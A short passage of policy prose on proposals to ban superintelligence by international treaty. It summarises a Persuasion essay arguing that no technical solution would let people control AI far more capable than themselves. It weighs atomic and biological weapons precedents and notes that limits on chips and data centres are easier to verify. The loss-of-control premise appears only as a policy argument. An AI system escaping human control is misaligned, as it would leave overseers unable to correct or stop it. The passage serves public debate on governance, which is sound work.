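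Refusing to build a technology also works only if others refuse, so it would probably need a treaty. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* calls for an international prohibition, arguing that no technical solution in sight would let people control AI far more capable than they are. The precedents are mixed, because governments failed to agree on international control of the atomic bomb in 1946 but banned biological weapons a generation later. A ban on superintelligence would need much better verification than the biological one, and, as with MAIM, it would be hard to find out what a rival's data centres are doing. Limits on chips and large data centres would be easier to check than limits on what an AI system can do, at least while the most capable systems need so many chips.
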